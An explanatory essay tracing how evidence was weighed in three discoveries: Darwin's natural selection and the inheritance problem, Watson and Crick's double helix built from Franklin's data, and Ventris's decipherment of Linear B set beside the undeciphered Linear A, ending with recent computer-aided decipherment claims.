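Darwin thought of natural selection before he did any of this work. The later evidence made the argument of the *Origin* much stronger.

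### Wallace and Matthew

In February 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting animals in the Malay Archipelago, wrote an essay that proposed essentially the same theory. He had already collected in the Amazon, and in 1855 he had published the rule that every new species appears close in place and time to a similar existing one. He too had read Lyell and Malthus, and he recalled thinking of Malthus during a fever. He sent the essay to Darwin, and Lyell and Hooker had it read, together with extracts from Darwin's writings, at the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858.

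Wallace did not use the breeders' evidence. He argued that domestic varieties tell us little about wild species because they would die out or revert in the wild. He started instead from the number of young that wild animals produce and the fact that most of them must die.

Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, had published a similar idea in 1831, in an appendix to *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*. He described a "natural process of selection" among surplus offspring and suggested it could produce new species when circumstances changed. When Matthew claimed priority in 1860, Darwin acknowledged that Matthew had anticipated him but said he had not known of the book.

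Matthew reached the idea of natural selection without the Galapagos birds, the barnacles or the pigeons, so common knowledge about breeding and overpopulation was enough to suggest it. But Malthus's essay had been in print since 1798, and very few of its many readers made the connection. The idea alone also persuaded hardly anyone. Thomas Bell, who had described the Beagle's reptiles, was president of the Linnean Society when it heard the papers by Darwin and Wallace in 1858. In 1859 he remarked that the past year had brought no discovery that would revolutionise a science.

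### The blending problem

Darwin did not know how inheritance works. Like most naturalists of his time, he generally assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits, as paints mix.

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin published a review of Darwin's book, also titled *The Origin of Species*, in which he argued against natural selection by assuming that offspring blend their parents' traits. Jenkin accepted that selection could improve an organ if many individuals varied in the same direction, but his objection concerned rare "sports", such as a child born with six fingers. Suppose that a million animals are born and 10,000 survive to breed. An ordinary animal has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving, and a sport with twice that chance will still probably die. If it does survive, its offspring will have only half its advantage, its grandchildren a quarter and its great-grandchildren an eighth.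 Jenkin calculated that about one and a half of the offspring would survive, then nearly two of the grandchildren and slightly more than two of the great-grandchildren. The advantage would soon be too small to matter. He also cited Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, which left too little time for so slow a process.

In 1871 A. S. Davis pointed out a mistake in this calculation, according to the University of Utah's *Jenkin's "swamping" argument*. Every animal has two parents, so in a population of constant size an average breeding animal must leave two surviving offspring, not one as Jenkin had assumed. With this correction, the sport has 3 surviving offspring, 7.5 surviving grandchildren and about 17 descendants in the next generation. Multiplying each number by the share of the advantage each descendant keeps gives totals of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.1 times the original advantage, so the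 advantage spreads thinly through the population instead of disappearing.

Blending causes a more general difficulty, which Fisher stated mathematically. Let x and y be the inherited differences of two parents from the average of their species, and let V be the variance, the average squared difference. If the parents mate at random, blending gives their offspring a difference of (x + y)/2, so the variance among offspring is:

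(V + V)/4 = V/2

Under blending inheritance, half of the variance disappears in every generation, and less than a thousandth is left after ten. For variation to persist, new changes must replace that half every generation, and almost every individual must carry some of these changes. Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, credit Jenkin with pointing out this loss, but the argument in his review of the *Origin of Species* is about single sports, which are individuals with a marked new variation.

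Darwin had seen part of the problem in 1842, when he wrote that free crossing makes a breed uniform. He supposed that changed living conditions and plentiful food disturb reproduction and so create new variation. But he noticed that wheat, cattle and sheep were still among the most variable domestic species after ages of cultivation, and their food supply could not have kept increasing all that time. According to Susan Morris's *Fleeming Jenkin and The Origin of Species* (1994), Darwin considered Jenkin's review the most valuable criticism he had read of his book.

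In 1868 Darwin proposed a mechanism of inheritance that he called pangenesis. In his account, every part of the body gives off tiny particles called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Some can lie dormant for generations, which would explain why a pigeon sometimes resembles a distant ancestor. A body altered by use or disuse would produce altered gemmules, so its offspring could inherit the change. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and breeding from them. The young showed no effect. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules travel in the blood, which kept the hypothesis consistent with Galton's result but made it harder to test.

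### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), had already published a better answer. Between 1856 and 1863 he grew about 28,000 pea plants and followed seven traits, each with two distinct forms. His work on seed shape shows the method:

1. He crossed plants from a line that always had round seeds with plants from a line that always had wrinkled ones. All the hybrid seeds were round.
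2. He let the hybrids fertilise themselves. They produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.
3. He grew 565 plants from these round seeds and let them fertilise themselves too. Of these, 193 produced only round seeds and 372 produced both kinds, a ratio of about 1 to 2.

Mendel proposed that each plant has two hereditary factors for seed shape, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. Each factor is either R, which produces round seeds whenever it is present, or r, which produces wrinkled seeds only when R is absent. A self-fertilised hybrid, Rr, should have offspring RR, Rr and rr in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1, so three-quarters of the seeds will be round, and one-third of those will breed true. The factor for wrinkled seeds passes through the hybrid unchanged, which blending inheritance cannot explain.

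Mendelian inheritance also removes the difficulty about variance, which blending would halve in each generation. If the two factors have frequencies p and q, random mating gives the three types in the proportions p² : 2pq : q² in every generation, as long as p and q stay the same. Chance slowly changes these frequencies, but Fisher calculated that in a population of n breeding individuals the variance would take about 1.4n generations to halve. For a million individuals, that is 1.4 million generations.

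Mendel's paper appeared in 1866 in the journal of Brünn's natural history society. Libraries in many countries received the journal, but few people cited the paper, and there is no good evidence that Darwin read it. Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist who corresponded with Mendel, encouraged him to work on hawkweeds. Neither man knew that hawkweeds mostly form seeds without fertilisation, so they did not show the same ratios as his peas. Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns drew attention to the paper in 1900, after obtaining similar results. Fisher argued in 1936 that Mendel's figures were suspiciously close to the expected ratios, but many later experiments have confirmed the ratios.

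Fisher thought that a theorist in the middle of the nineteenth century could have worked out most of Mendel's system from a few simple assumptions. The exception was the independent inheritance of different traits, which he thought a theorist would hardly have dared to assume. Suitable observations were available. In the 1820s the English gardener John Goss crossed peas and saw a lost seed colour return in the second generation, but he did not count the seeds.

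Darwin crossed ordinary snapdragons with an abnormal, symmetrical form, and all the hybrids looked ordinary. Among their offspring he counted 88 ordinary plants, 37 abnormal ones and 2 intermediates. Leaving out the intermediates, a 3 to 1 ratio would give about 94 ordinary plants and 31 abnormal ones, and chance alone would produce a difference from those numbers at least as large as Darwin's about a quarter of the time. Darwin explained the result by competing tendencies in the plants and did not look for a fixed ratio. He could not have established one with only 125 plants, but he could have grown more.

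### The moth with the long tongue

In 1862 Darwin examined *Angraecum sesquipedale*, a white orchid from Madagascar. Its nectar fills only the lowest inch and a half of a tube 11½ inches (29 centimetres) long. Darwin predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue 10 or 11 inches long, which could reach the nectar and carry the pollen. He suggested that the tongue and the tube had lengthened together, each driving the other, because moths with longer tongues obtained more nectar and orchids with deeper tubes made the moths push in far enough to pick up pollen.

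Wallace wrote in 1867 that naturalists should look for the moth Darwin had predicted as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a hawkmoth from Madagascar with a tongue long enough to reach the orchid's nectar and named it *praedicta*. Naturalists did not report seeing it visit the orchid until the 1990s.

This was a successful novel prediction, but it did little to favour natural selection over its main rival, design by a Creator. The Duke of Argyll cited the same orchid as evidence of design, and a Creator who put nectar at the bottom of such a tube would presumably also have made an insect that could reach it. The moth was likely under both theories, so the likelihood ratio between them was close to 1. The discovery mainly confirmed what Darwin had learned from studying other orchids, that orchids depend on insects to carry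 their pollen.

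## The double helix and other researchers' data

DNA is the molecule that carries genetic information. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure in Cambridge early in 1953 and published it that April in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*. In their model, two long chains wind around a common axis. Watson and Crick did almost no laboratory work on DNA themselves and built models from other people's measurements, some of which were unpublished.

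Chemists already knew that a single DNA chain is a string of nucleotides, each consisting of a phosphate group, a sugar and a base. The phosphates and sugars alternate to form a backbone, and one base is attached to each sugar. Two of the four bases, adenine and guanine, are purines, which have two rings of atoms. The other two, cytosine and thymine, are pyrimidines, which are smaller and have one ring. Nobody knew how many chains a DNA molecule has, whether the bases point inwards or outwards, or what holds the chains together.

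Watson and Crick had five main inputs:

| Input | Who produced it | How Watson and Crick got it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of the four bases | Erwin Chargaff, Columbia University | Published papers |
| Theory of X-ray diffraction by a helix | Crick with William Cochran and Vladimir Vand, and separately Alexander Stokes at King's College London | Crick's own work |
| X-ray photographs of DNA | Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, King's | Maurice Wilkins of King's showed Watson one |
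| Measurements and crystal symmetry | Franklin and Gosling | A Medical Research Council report, from Max Perutz in Cambridge |
| Correct chemical forms of the bases | Jerry Donohue, a chemist | He shared their office |

### From the photographs to a helix

X-rays passing through a crystal or fibre scatter off the atoms and make a pattern of spots on film. The brightness of each spot gives the strength of a scattered wave but not its phase, the position of its peaks and troughs. Without the phases, crystallographers cannot calculate a structure directly from the pattern. But they can calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce, so one approach is to build a model and compare its calculated pattern with the photograph.

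Earlier photographs of DNA were hard to interpret. Franklin and Gosling (1953), in *The Structure of Sodium Thymonucleate Fibres*, showed that DNA has two forms and that humidity determines which one appears. At 75 per cent humidity their fibres usually gave the A form, which repeats every 28 ångströms. At 92 per cent they gave the B form, which repeats every 34. According to Aaron Klug, in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* (2004), earlier researchers had mostly photographed mixtures of the two without knowing it.

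The B pattern leads to the main dimensions in four steps:

1. The spots form a cross. Seen from the side, a helix looks like a zigzag. The strokes that slant one way scatter X-rays into one arm of the cross, and the strokes that slant the other way produce the other arm.
2. The spots lie on evenly spaced horizontal lines. The closer the lines, the longer the distance over which the structure repeats. Here that distance is 34 ångströms.
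3. Strong spots at the top and bottom of the pattern correspond to a spacing of 3.4 ångströms, the distance between one flat base and the next in the stack.
4. Dividing 34 by 3.4 gives ten units in each repeat. If the repeat is one full turn, each unit is rotated by 36 degrees from the one below it.

The cross in the X-ray photograph does not show how many chains there are. Franklin had measured the density of the A form, which gave a best estimate of 16 to 24 nucleotides per molecule in each repeat. With ten nucleotides per chain in each repeat, two chains would have 20 and three would have 30. This favoured two chains, but only if the count stayed about the same when the A form changed into the B form.

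### Two chains in opposite directions

The Medical Research Council report gave the symmetry of the A form's crystals, which crystallographers label C2. A crystal with this symmetry looks the same after a half-turn about a certain axis, which in DNA lies at right angles to the fibre.

A DNA chain has a direction because each phosphate joins the third carbon atom of one sugar to the fifth carbon atom of the next. A half-turn about an axis across the fibre reverses this direction, so every chain running up the molecule must have a partner running down. Franklin had concluded from the density that each molecule had two or three chains, and three chains cannot be paired this way.

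Crick had already heard that the crystals were monoclinic, a broader class that includes C2. But the axis could have lain along the fibre, and a half-turn about the fibre would leave every chain's direction unchanged. The report ruled out an axis along the fibre. Klug points out that Crick was familiar with C2 because the haemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate had the same symmetry.

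The symmetry also helped Crick correct a mistake that the 34-ångström repeat had not exposed. Watson had started to build a model with two chains running in the same direction, each completing a turn every 68 ångströms, or 20 nucleotides. With one chain half a turn behind the other, the whole structure would still repeat every 34 ångströms. But neighbouring nucleotides were then only 18 degrees apart, which pushed their sugars too close together. If the chains run in opposite directions, one is not a shifted copy of the other, so each must complete a turn in 34 ångströms. Crick doubled the angle to 36 degrees, and Watson found the chain easier to build.

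### Pairing the bases

Watson then had to fit the bases between the two backbones. Hydrogen bonds, weak attractions involving a hydrogen atom, could hold a base on one chain to a base on the other. Where these bonds can form depends on where each base has its hydrogen atoms. Watson was using the wrong chemical forms of the bases and trying to pair each base with another of the same kind. In the last week of February, Donohue told him the forms were wrong.

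Using the correct forms, Watson arranged cardboard shapes of the bases and found that adenine paired with thymine has almost the same outline as guanine paired with cytosine. Each pair has one purine and one pyrimidine, so the molecule stays the same width. Each pair also fits either way round. The backbones can therefore be completely regular while the order of the bases varies freely, which allows DNA to carry information.

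The pairing explained Chargaff's finding that DNA contains nearly equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. The ratios alone suggest that the bases are matched in some way, but do not show that matching bases touch or belong to different chains. Klug describes the ratios as a consequence of Watson's pairing scheme. Watson and Crick already knew the ratios, so they were not a novel prediction. But Watson reached the pairs by fitting shapes, so the ratios were not simply built into the model.

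### Two models that failed

Watson and Crick had built a wrong model in 1951. That November, Watson heard Franklin describe her results at King's, misunderstood the crystal measurements and took a wrong figure for the water content back to Cambridge. Within a week he and Crick had a model with three chains. The phosphates were in the centre, with positive ions to neutralise their negative charges, and the bases pointed outwards.

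Franklin asked where the water was, and Watson and Crick told her there was none. The A form could hold up to about eight water molecules per nucleotide, according to Franklin and Gosling's later figures. Phosphates attract water, and DNA fibres absorb it very quickly, so the phosphates are probably on the outside, where water can reach them. Franklin had already placed them there in her notes for the talk. The information Watson and Crick needed was therefore available, but Watson had not understood it. Their laboratory head, Lawrence Bragg, told them to stop working on DNA.

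Linus Pauling, the leading structural chemist of the time, made a similar mistake with Robert Corey. Their model, which reached Cambridge in January 1953, also had three chains with the phosphates in the centre. According to the Exploratorium science museum's annotations to Watson and Crick's paper, King's had refused to show Pauling its photographs, so he relied on older, poorer ones.

Pauling and Corey also left a hydrogen atom on each phosphate, which made it electrically neutral. Watson and Crick objected that the fibres were made of the salt of DNA, in which the phosphates lack those hydrogens and carry negative charges. Charged phosphates packed together in the centre would repel one another. Franklin and Gosling added that the model could not easily explain why DNA swells and dissolves in water. Better photographs would have helped Pauling, but he could have found the mistake about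 the charges with the chemistry he already knew.

Bragg let Watson and Crick resume work because he feared that Pauling would soon correct his own model. They later described their structure as resting "mainly though not entirely" on published data and chemical arguments. This understates how much they relied on King's, since Pauling also had the published data and was the better chemist. In *The Complementary Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1954), Crick and Watson acknowledged that without the King's data, formulating their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

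### How close Franklin came

Franklin had almost all the same inputs. In May 1952 she used helix theory to analyse a photograph of the B form. Her notebook for 19 January 1953 lists Chargaff's ratios and refers to June Broomhead's crystal structures of adenine and guanine, which showed the correct forms of those two bases.

Franklin spent most of 1952 on the A form of DNA, because the sharper spots in its X-ray pattern offered more precise information. She preferred to calculate what she could from the brightness of the spots instead of guessing at models. That spring, an unusual pattern from one fibre suggested that the A form might not be a helix. Crick told her to ignore it as an accident, but she spent months trying other shapes, including rods and sheets.

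Franklin had reported the C2 symmetry in her 1951 talk, but she did not realise that it implied chains running in opposite directions. She later told Klug, who worked with her on viruses, that she could have kicked herself. In January 1953 her calculations led her to two chains running in opposite directions in the A form, and on 24 February she decided that the B form also had two chains. A draft dated 17 March, one day before Watson and Crick's manuscript reached King's, describes the B form as two helical chains with the phosphates on the outside.

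The draft did not say that the chains in the B form run in opposite directions, and it did not pair the bases. Franklin and Gosling had suggested that the two purines could replace each other in the A form, and so could the two pyrimidines, but this was well short of pairing a particular purine with a particular pyrimidine.

In *The double helix*, Crick (1974) wrote that Franklin was "only two steps away from the solution" and doubted that the discovery could have been delayed by more than two or three years. But she was about to leave King's and give up DNA, so someone else might have taken those steps. Wilkins was planning to work on the problem full time and try building models.

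In 2023 Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort, biographers of Crick and Watson, challenged the popular account that Watson and Crick stole Franklin's data. They relied partly on an overlooked letter and an unpublished news article, both from 1953, and concluded that Franklin was an equal contributor (University of Manchester, *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted*, 2023). The letter invited Crick to a talk by Franklin, and Cobb and Comfort took it as a sign that she expected Perutz to share her results with Crick (Science News, *What was Rosalind Franklin's true role in the discovery of DNA's double helix?*). But Klug writes that in February 1953 Franklin did not know Watson and Crick had gone back to building models, so the two sides did not have equal access to each other's work.

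According to the Science Museum's *Rosalind Franklin's role revealed on the 70th anniversary of the DNA double helix breakthrough*, Cobb and Comfort also argue that Photograph 51, a picture of the B form from May 1952, played only a small part. Wilkins showed it to Watson early in 1953, and Watson later recalled that his pulse began to race. But Crick had not seen the photograph when he and Watson built the model, and he wrote that Watson had not remembered enough of it for a detailed analysis. The photograph encouraged Watson to start building models again, but its cross-shaped pattern indicated only a helix, which Franklin had already proposed in 1951. The C2 symmetry in the report did more to determine the structure.

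### Why the model was still unproved

Watson and Crick wrote that their structure "must be regarded as unproved" until researchers had checked it against better data. The photographs of DNA showed no distinct spots for spacings below 2.5 ångströms, while bonded atoms in the molecule are typically about 1.5 ångströms apart. Researchers could therefore use the photographs to rule out many models, but not to locate each atom.

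The base pairs were especially uncertain. Adenine and thymine can form hydrogen bonds in more than one arrangement, and Crick notes that crystals of the paired bases usually showed a different arrangement from the one in the model. In 1956 Gunther Stent and Donohue, whose advice had made the pairing possible, published a rival structure in which each base pairs with its own kind. Liebe Cavalieri later claimed that DNA had four chains. Watson and Crick had also placed the backbones too far from the axis. Wilkins and his colleagues spent about seven years collecting better X-ray data and correcting such details.

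Support for the general design came sooner, in July 1953, when Franklin and Gosling's *Evidence for 2-chain helix in crystalline structure of sodium deoxyribonucleate* showed that two chains running in opposite directions also fit the A form. Watson and Crick had already used that form's symmetry, but the detailed comparison was new.

Arthur Kornberg and his colleagues counted neighbouring bases in 1961 to test chemically whether the chains run in opposite directions. If they do, AG on one chain lies opposite CT on the other, each read in its own chain's direction, so AG and CT should be equally common. If the chains ran in the same direction, AG would be as common as TC instead. The counts showed the pattern expected for opposite directions.

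### The Meselson and Stahl experiment

In *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* (1953), Watson and Crick proposed that the two chains separate and each acts as a template for a new partner. Base pairing made this plausible, but cells might have copied DNA in another way.

Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested the proposal in 1958. As *Understanding biochemistry* describes, they grew bacteria with a heavy isotope of nitrogen, so that the DNA became heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen, so that any new DNA would be light. They spun the DNA in a centrifuge to separate it by density. Three ways of copying predicted different results:

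| How cells copy DNA | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each old chain gets a new partner | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |
| The old molecule stays whole | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Pieces of old DNA are spread through all chains | All half-heavy | All between half-heavy and light |

After one round all the DNA was half-heavy, which ruled out the second possibility. After two rounds there were equal amounts of half-heavy and light DNA, which ruled out the third.

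The experiment strongly supported the proposed method of copying, but it did not test the molecule's shape. Two chains lying side by side without winding around each other would have given the same densities, as long as each old chain stayed joined to a new one.

### Side-by-side models and single crystals

Some researchers proposed side-by-side models of DNA in the 1970s. The double helix has to unwind before its chains can separate, and with ten base pairs per turn, a molecule of a million pairs has 100,000 turns. In these models, the chains twist a short way in one direction and then back again, so they can separate with little unwinding.

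Crystals of short nucleic acids with known sequences gave much sharper evidence than fibres. In 1973 Alexander Rich and his colleagues published two structures of very short pieces of RNA, a close relative of DNA, at a resolution of about 0.9 ångströms. The structures showed the expected base pairs and, in Crick's view, made it highly likely that nucleic acid helices are right-handed.

Klug dates the formal proof of DNA's structure to the crystal structure of a piece 12 base pairs long, which Horace Drew, Richard Dickerson and their colleagues described in 1981. They used heavy atoms to recover the phases missing from the X-ray data, so they could calculate the structure without first assuming a double helix. They found a right-handed helix of two chains running in opposite directions, with the base pairs that Watson and Crick had proposed.

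## Linear B, which was deciphered, and Linear A, which was not

Linear A and Linear B are writing systems from Bronze Age Crete. The Minoans, who built the island's first palaces, used Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC. Greek-speaking Mycenaeans adapted it into Linear B, which they used on Crete and the Greek mainland until about 1200 BC. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered Linear B in 1952. Like Watson and Crick, he worked mostly from material others had collected. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, although researchers can pronounce much of it.

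Far more Linear B survives than Linear A. Aurora's *DĀMOS*, a database of the published Linear B texts, counts about 5,900 documents, many of them short or broken, with tens of thousands of signs in total. The Italian research council's *A major addition to the Linear A corpus* (CNR, 2025) counts 1,534 inscriptions and 7,574 signs, or about five signs per inscription. Printed as letters, the Linear A signs would fill about four pages of a book.

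### Kober's word groups

Arthur Evans began digging up Linear B tablets at Knossos in 1900, but he had published only a small part of them when he died in 1941. Linear B has about 87 signs for sounds, which suggested that it was a syllabary, a script where each sign stands for a syllable such as *ka* or *ti*. Alphabets usually have 20 to 40 signs, and a script with a sign for every word needs thousands. Linear B also has over 100 signs for goods, people and animals. Many of these are recognisable pictures, so scholars could often tell what a tablet was about before they could read it.

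The American classicist Alice Kober looked for patterns that did not depend on guessing the language. In the 1940s she found groups of words with the same beginning and different endings. Here are three groups of this kind, with each sign replaced by its modern catalogue number:

| Short form | Longer forms |
|---|---|
| 70-52-12 | 70-52-41-36 and 70-52-41-57 |
| 08-73-30-12 | 08-73-30-41-36 and 08-73-30-41-57 |
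| 03-28-05 | 03-28-37-36 and 03-28-37-57 |

Kober recognised this as inflection, the changing of word endings that Latin and many other languages use. Suppose a stem ends in a consonant and its endings begin with vowels. A syllabary has to write the stem's last consonant and the ending's first vowel as one sign. A new ending changes that sign, but the consonant in it stays the same. Signs 12 and 41 should therefore share a consonant, and so should 05 and 37. If all three groups take the same endings, 12 and 05 share a vowel, and so do 41 and 37:

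| | One vowel | Another vowel |
|---|---|---|
| One consonant | 41 | 12 |
| Another consonant | 37 | 05 |

By 1948 Kober had arranged ten signs like this without giving a sound to any of them. She died in 1950.

This method needs an accurate list of signs. Scribes drew the same sign in different ways, so anyone who mistook two versions of one sign for two signs would have found false patterns. Emmett Bennett, another American, compared the handwriting on tablets that Carl Blegen had excavated at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1939. He published the tablets in 1951 with a reliable sign list.

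### From the grid to Greek

Ventris extended Kober's table into a grid of most of the common signs. He used variant spellings of the same word and the different endings beside pictures of men and women. He also counted how often each sign occurred at different positions in a word. A syllabary of this kind needs a plain vowel sign mainly when a word begins with a vowel, so a sign that is common at the start of words and rare elsewhere is probably a vowel.

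The grid showed which signs shared a sound, but not what any of the sounds were. Ventris got them from place names, because a tablet from Knossos was likely to mention nearby towns, and some Cretan towns had kept their names into classical times. The name of Knossos itself comes out as follows:

1. Sign 08 begins many words, so Ventris guessed that it was the vowel *a*.
2. Signs 06 and 37 look like *na* and *ti* in a later syllabary from Cyprus, which scholars could already read.
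3. The grid put sign 30 in the same row as 06 and the same column as 37, so it should be *ni*.
4. The word 08-73-30-12 is then *a-?-ni-?*. Amnisos was the harbour of Knossos. A syllabary cannot write *m* directly before *n*, so the name would become *a-mi-ni-so*, with the final *s* left out. This makes 73 *mi* and 12 *so*.
5. Sign 52 is in the row of *ni* and the column of *so*, so it is *no*. Sign 70 is also in the column of *so*, so it ends in *o*.
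6. The word 70-52-12 is therefore *?o-no-so*. If it is Knossos, sign 70 is *ko*.

A wrong guess would soon have produced nonsense elsewhere, because each new value also fixed part of the sound of every other sign in its row and column of the grid. Instead, the guesses turned Kober's third group into *pa-i-to*, the town of Phaistos, and the longer forms into words such as *ko-no-si-jo*, "of Knossos".

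Place names do not identify a language, because newcomers often keep the names they find. When Ventris applied the new values to ordinary words, he found Greek, although he had long expected the language to be related to Etruscan. The word before totals was *to-so*, like Greek *tosos* ("so much"), and the words for boy and girl were *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, early forms of *kouros* and *kourē*. In June 1952 he sent colleagues a note suggesting that the language might be Greek, and called the note a "frivolous digression". He then worked out the details with John Chadwick, a Cambridge specialist in early Greek.

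Evans himself had found a clue that Linear B recorded Greek. Two signs beside a picture of a horse without a mane would read *po-lo* if they had the same sounds as similar signs from Cyprus, and *pōlos* is Greek for a foal. He dismissed the reading because he was sure the rulers of Knossos had not spoken Greek.

### The tripod tablet

A reasonable objection to the Greek reading was that, with such loose spelling rules, a determined reader might find Greek in a text that was not Greek. Linear B does not distinguish *l* from *r*, and it leaves out many consonants at the ends of syllables, so one spelling can fit several Greek words. For example, *pa-te* can be *patēr* ("father") or *pantes* ("all").

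In 1952 Blegen excavated more tablets at Pylos. The following spring he tried Ventris's values on one that listed vessels, each with a picture and a number. Beside a picture of three-legged cauldrons and the number 2, he read *ti-ri-po-de*, which is Greek for two tripods. Further along, the tablet showed cups with four handles, three handles or none, and each picture had the matching word beside it: *qe-to-ro-we* ("four-eared"), *ti-ri-o-we* or *ti-ri-jo-we* ("three-eared") and *a-no-we* ("without ears"). Blegen wrote to Ventris and asked, "Is coincidence excluded?"

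A rough calculation suggests that the match between the words and the drawings was not chance. If the sound values were wrong, and gave a random sequence for the four signs beside the cauldrons, there were 87⁴, or about 57 million, possible sequences. Even if 100 of them would have passed as a Greek name for the vessel, the chance of getting one was about one in 570,000, and the descriptions of the handles also had to match the drawings.

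Ventris had not used this tablet to work out his values, so its contents were a novel prediction. The pictures also showed, independently of any theory about the words' sounds, what the words should mean. Most specialists accepted the decipherment soon afterwards.

### How much text a decipherment needs

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a way to estimate how much text a codebreaker needs. Many different keys will turn a very short coded message into something sensible. A longer message rules out more of them. The unicity distance is the length at which only one sensible solution should be left:

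unicity distance = H / D

H is the size of the key in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely keys. D is the redundancy per sign, the number of bits by which the patterns of the language narrow down each sign. For example, a cipher that swaps the 26 letters of the alphabet has 26! possible keys, so H is about 88 bits. For English, D is about 3.2 bits a letter, so 28 letters should be enough to determine the key.

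If each of 87 signs could stand for any of 87 syllables, there are 87! possible keys, or about 440 bits. Nobody knows the redundancy of the Minoan language, but three assumed values give these results:

| Assumed redundancy per sign | Unicity distance |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 440 signs |
| 2 bits | 220 signs |
| 3 bits | 147 signs |

The Linear A corpus has 7,574 signs, between 17 and 52 times the estimated unicity distance. But the estimate assumes that the codebreaker knows the language, because otherwise there is no way to tell a sensible solution from nonsense. The language of Linear A is unknown, so the corpus can exceed the unicity distance and still be unreadable. Much of the text is also names, abbreviations and signs for goods, which have less redundancy than ordinary sentences.

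Ventris did not know the language of Linear B at first either. The grid helped because he could build it from the tablets alone, and it made the key much smaller. If a grid of 12 consonants and 5 vowels is complete except for the sounds, there are 12! × 5! ways to fill them in. Choosing the right one takes about 36 bits of information, compared with 440 without the grid, and a few place names can supply much of that. He was also fortunate that scholars knew a later form of the language.

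### What is known of Linear A

Linear A's numbers are easy to read because Linear B uses the same number signs, as Tomas shows in *Linear B*. The scripts also share about 60 syllable signs. Researchers usually give these the sounds they have in Linear B, assuming that the Mycenaeans kept the sounds when they borrowed the signs. Place names give this assumption some support. The sequence *pa-i-to*, which spells Phaistos in Linear B, also appears on Linear A tablets from Haghia Triada, a few kilometres from Phaistos.

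Researchers have used arithmetic to work out the meaning of one Linear A word. A tablet from Haghia Triada lists the quantities 5½, 56, 27½, 18, 19 and 5, followed by *ku-ro* and 130½. The quantities actually add up to 131, but other tablets follow the same pattern, so *ku-ro* must mean "total". *The Signs of Linear A*, which describes an online database of the inscriptions, calls knowledge of this word's meaning "more of an exception than the rule". Most other words appear in lists beside goods and numbers, and could be personal names, place names or descriptions.

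The longer religious texts are mostly on stone vessels and repeat a set of phrases known as the libation formula. The linguist Brent Davis has used the order of these phrases to argue that Minoan sentences began with the verb. Like Kober's results for Linear B, this describes a grammatical pattern without establishing what the words mean.

Scholars have proposed several relatives for the language. In 1957 Cyrus Gordon argued that it was Semitic, the family that includes Hebrew and Akkadian. His evidence included *ku-ro*, because the Semitic word for "all" is *kull* and the script does not separate *r* from *l*. Jan Best argued for Luwian, an Indo-European language of ancient Turkey. Neither proposal won general acceptance, and *The Signs of Linear A* finds that Minoan does not seem to belong to either family. Salgarella's *Writing in Bronze Age Crete* (2025) still describes the script as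 undeciphered.

### Decipherment by computer

*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) introduces a program that matches words in a lost language with related words in a known one. The program alternates between using a neural network to learn which signs correspond to which letters, based on the current list of matched words, and using those correspondences to find the best matching for the whole vocabulary at once. Matching the whole vocabulary together prevents too many Linear B words from being matched with the same Greek word. The program correctly matched 67.3 per cent of the Linear B words that have Greek relatives.

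The result was impressive for a method not designed for one particular pair of languages. Luo and colleagues also tested it on Ugaritic, an ancient relative of Hebrew. But they had to give the program Greek to compare with Linear B, whereas Ventris had spent years without knowing that Greek was the right language. They could score its answers only because he had already deciphered the script. For Linear A, nobody knows which vocabulary to supply, and there is no list of correct answers.

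### New inscriptions and new claims

The longest known Linear A inscription is on an ivory ring from a religious building in the town of Knossos. Kanta, Nakassis and colleagues (2024) describe the ring in *An archaeological and epigraphical overview of some inscriptions*. It has about 119 signs, of which about 84 survive at least in part. The previous longest text, a tablet with 105 signs, has only about 60 without numerals and dividers. The ring has pictures of animals and vases as well as groups of syllable signs. Few of these groups match known ones, so researchers have few chances to compare the same word in two contexts.

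The ring's ivory handle was more immediately useful. It has six different fraction signs in a row, possibly in order of size. If so, according to Kanta and colleagues, the order differs from every one that scholars had suggested, including one from a 2021 computational and statistical study. This one object may therefore have overturned conclusions that researchers had drawn carefully from all the older texts.

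Davis has also compared Linear A with the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Crete with 45 different signs in an unknown script. Naked Science's *Лингвист восстановил возможное звучание всех знаков Фестского диска*, a Russian report, says that he gave every sign a trial sound and then found 108 of the disc's 115 different pairs of neighbouring syllables in Linear A texts. This fits his theory that the two scripts record the same language or closely related ones. But where a sign had no clear counterpart, he chose the sound that gave more matches. For one sign, he chose *qi* over *wa* because *qi-tu* occurs twice in Linear A and *wa-tu* once. The high number of matches is therefore partly accommodation. Davis does not claim to have deciphered the disc.

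Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, made a much bolder claim in June 2026. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blog post by an acquaintance of his, reports that he reads Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. He began with the first word of the libation formula, *a-ta-i-\*301-wa-ja*, in which \*301 is a sign not found in Linear B. He read this sign as *na* and connected the word with the Semitic root *n-w-y*, "to dwell". He then used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write programs that tested his ideas on the digitised texts. He has proposed sounds for 40 signs and English meanings for 408 words.

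One difficulty is that Linear A already has a sign for *na*, which occurs four times in the inscription that AI Clambake quotes. Syllabaries sometimes have two signs for similar sounds, but Di Mino would need to explain why the scribe used a different sign here.

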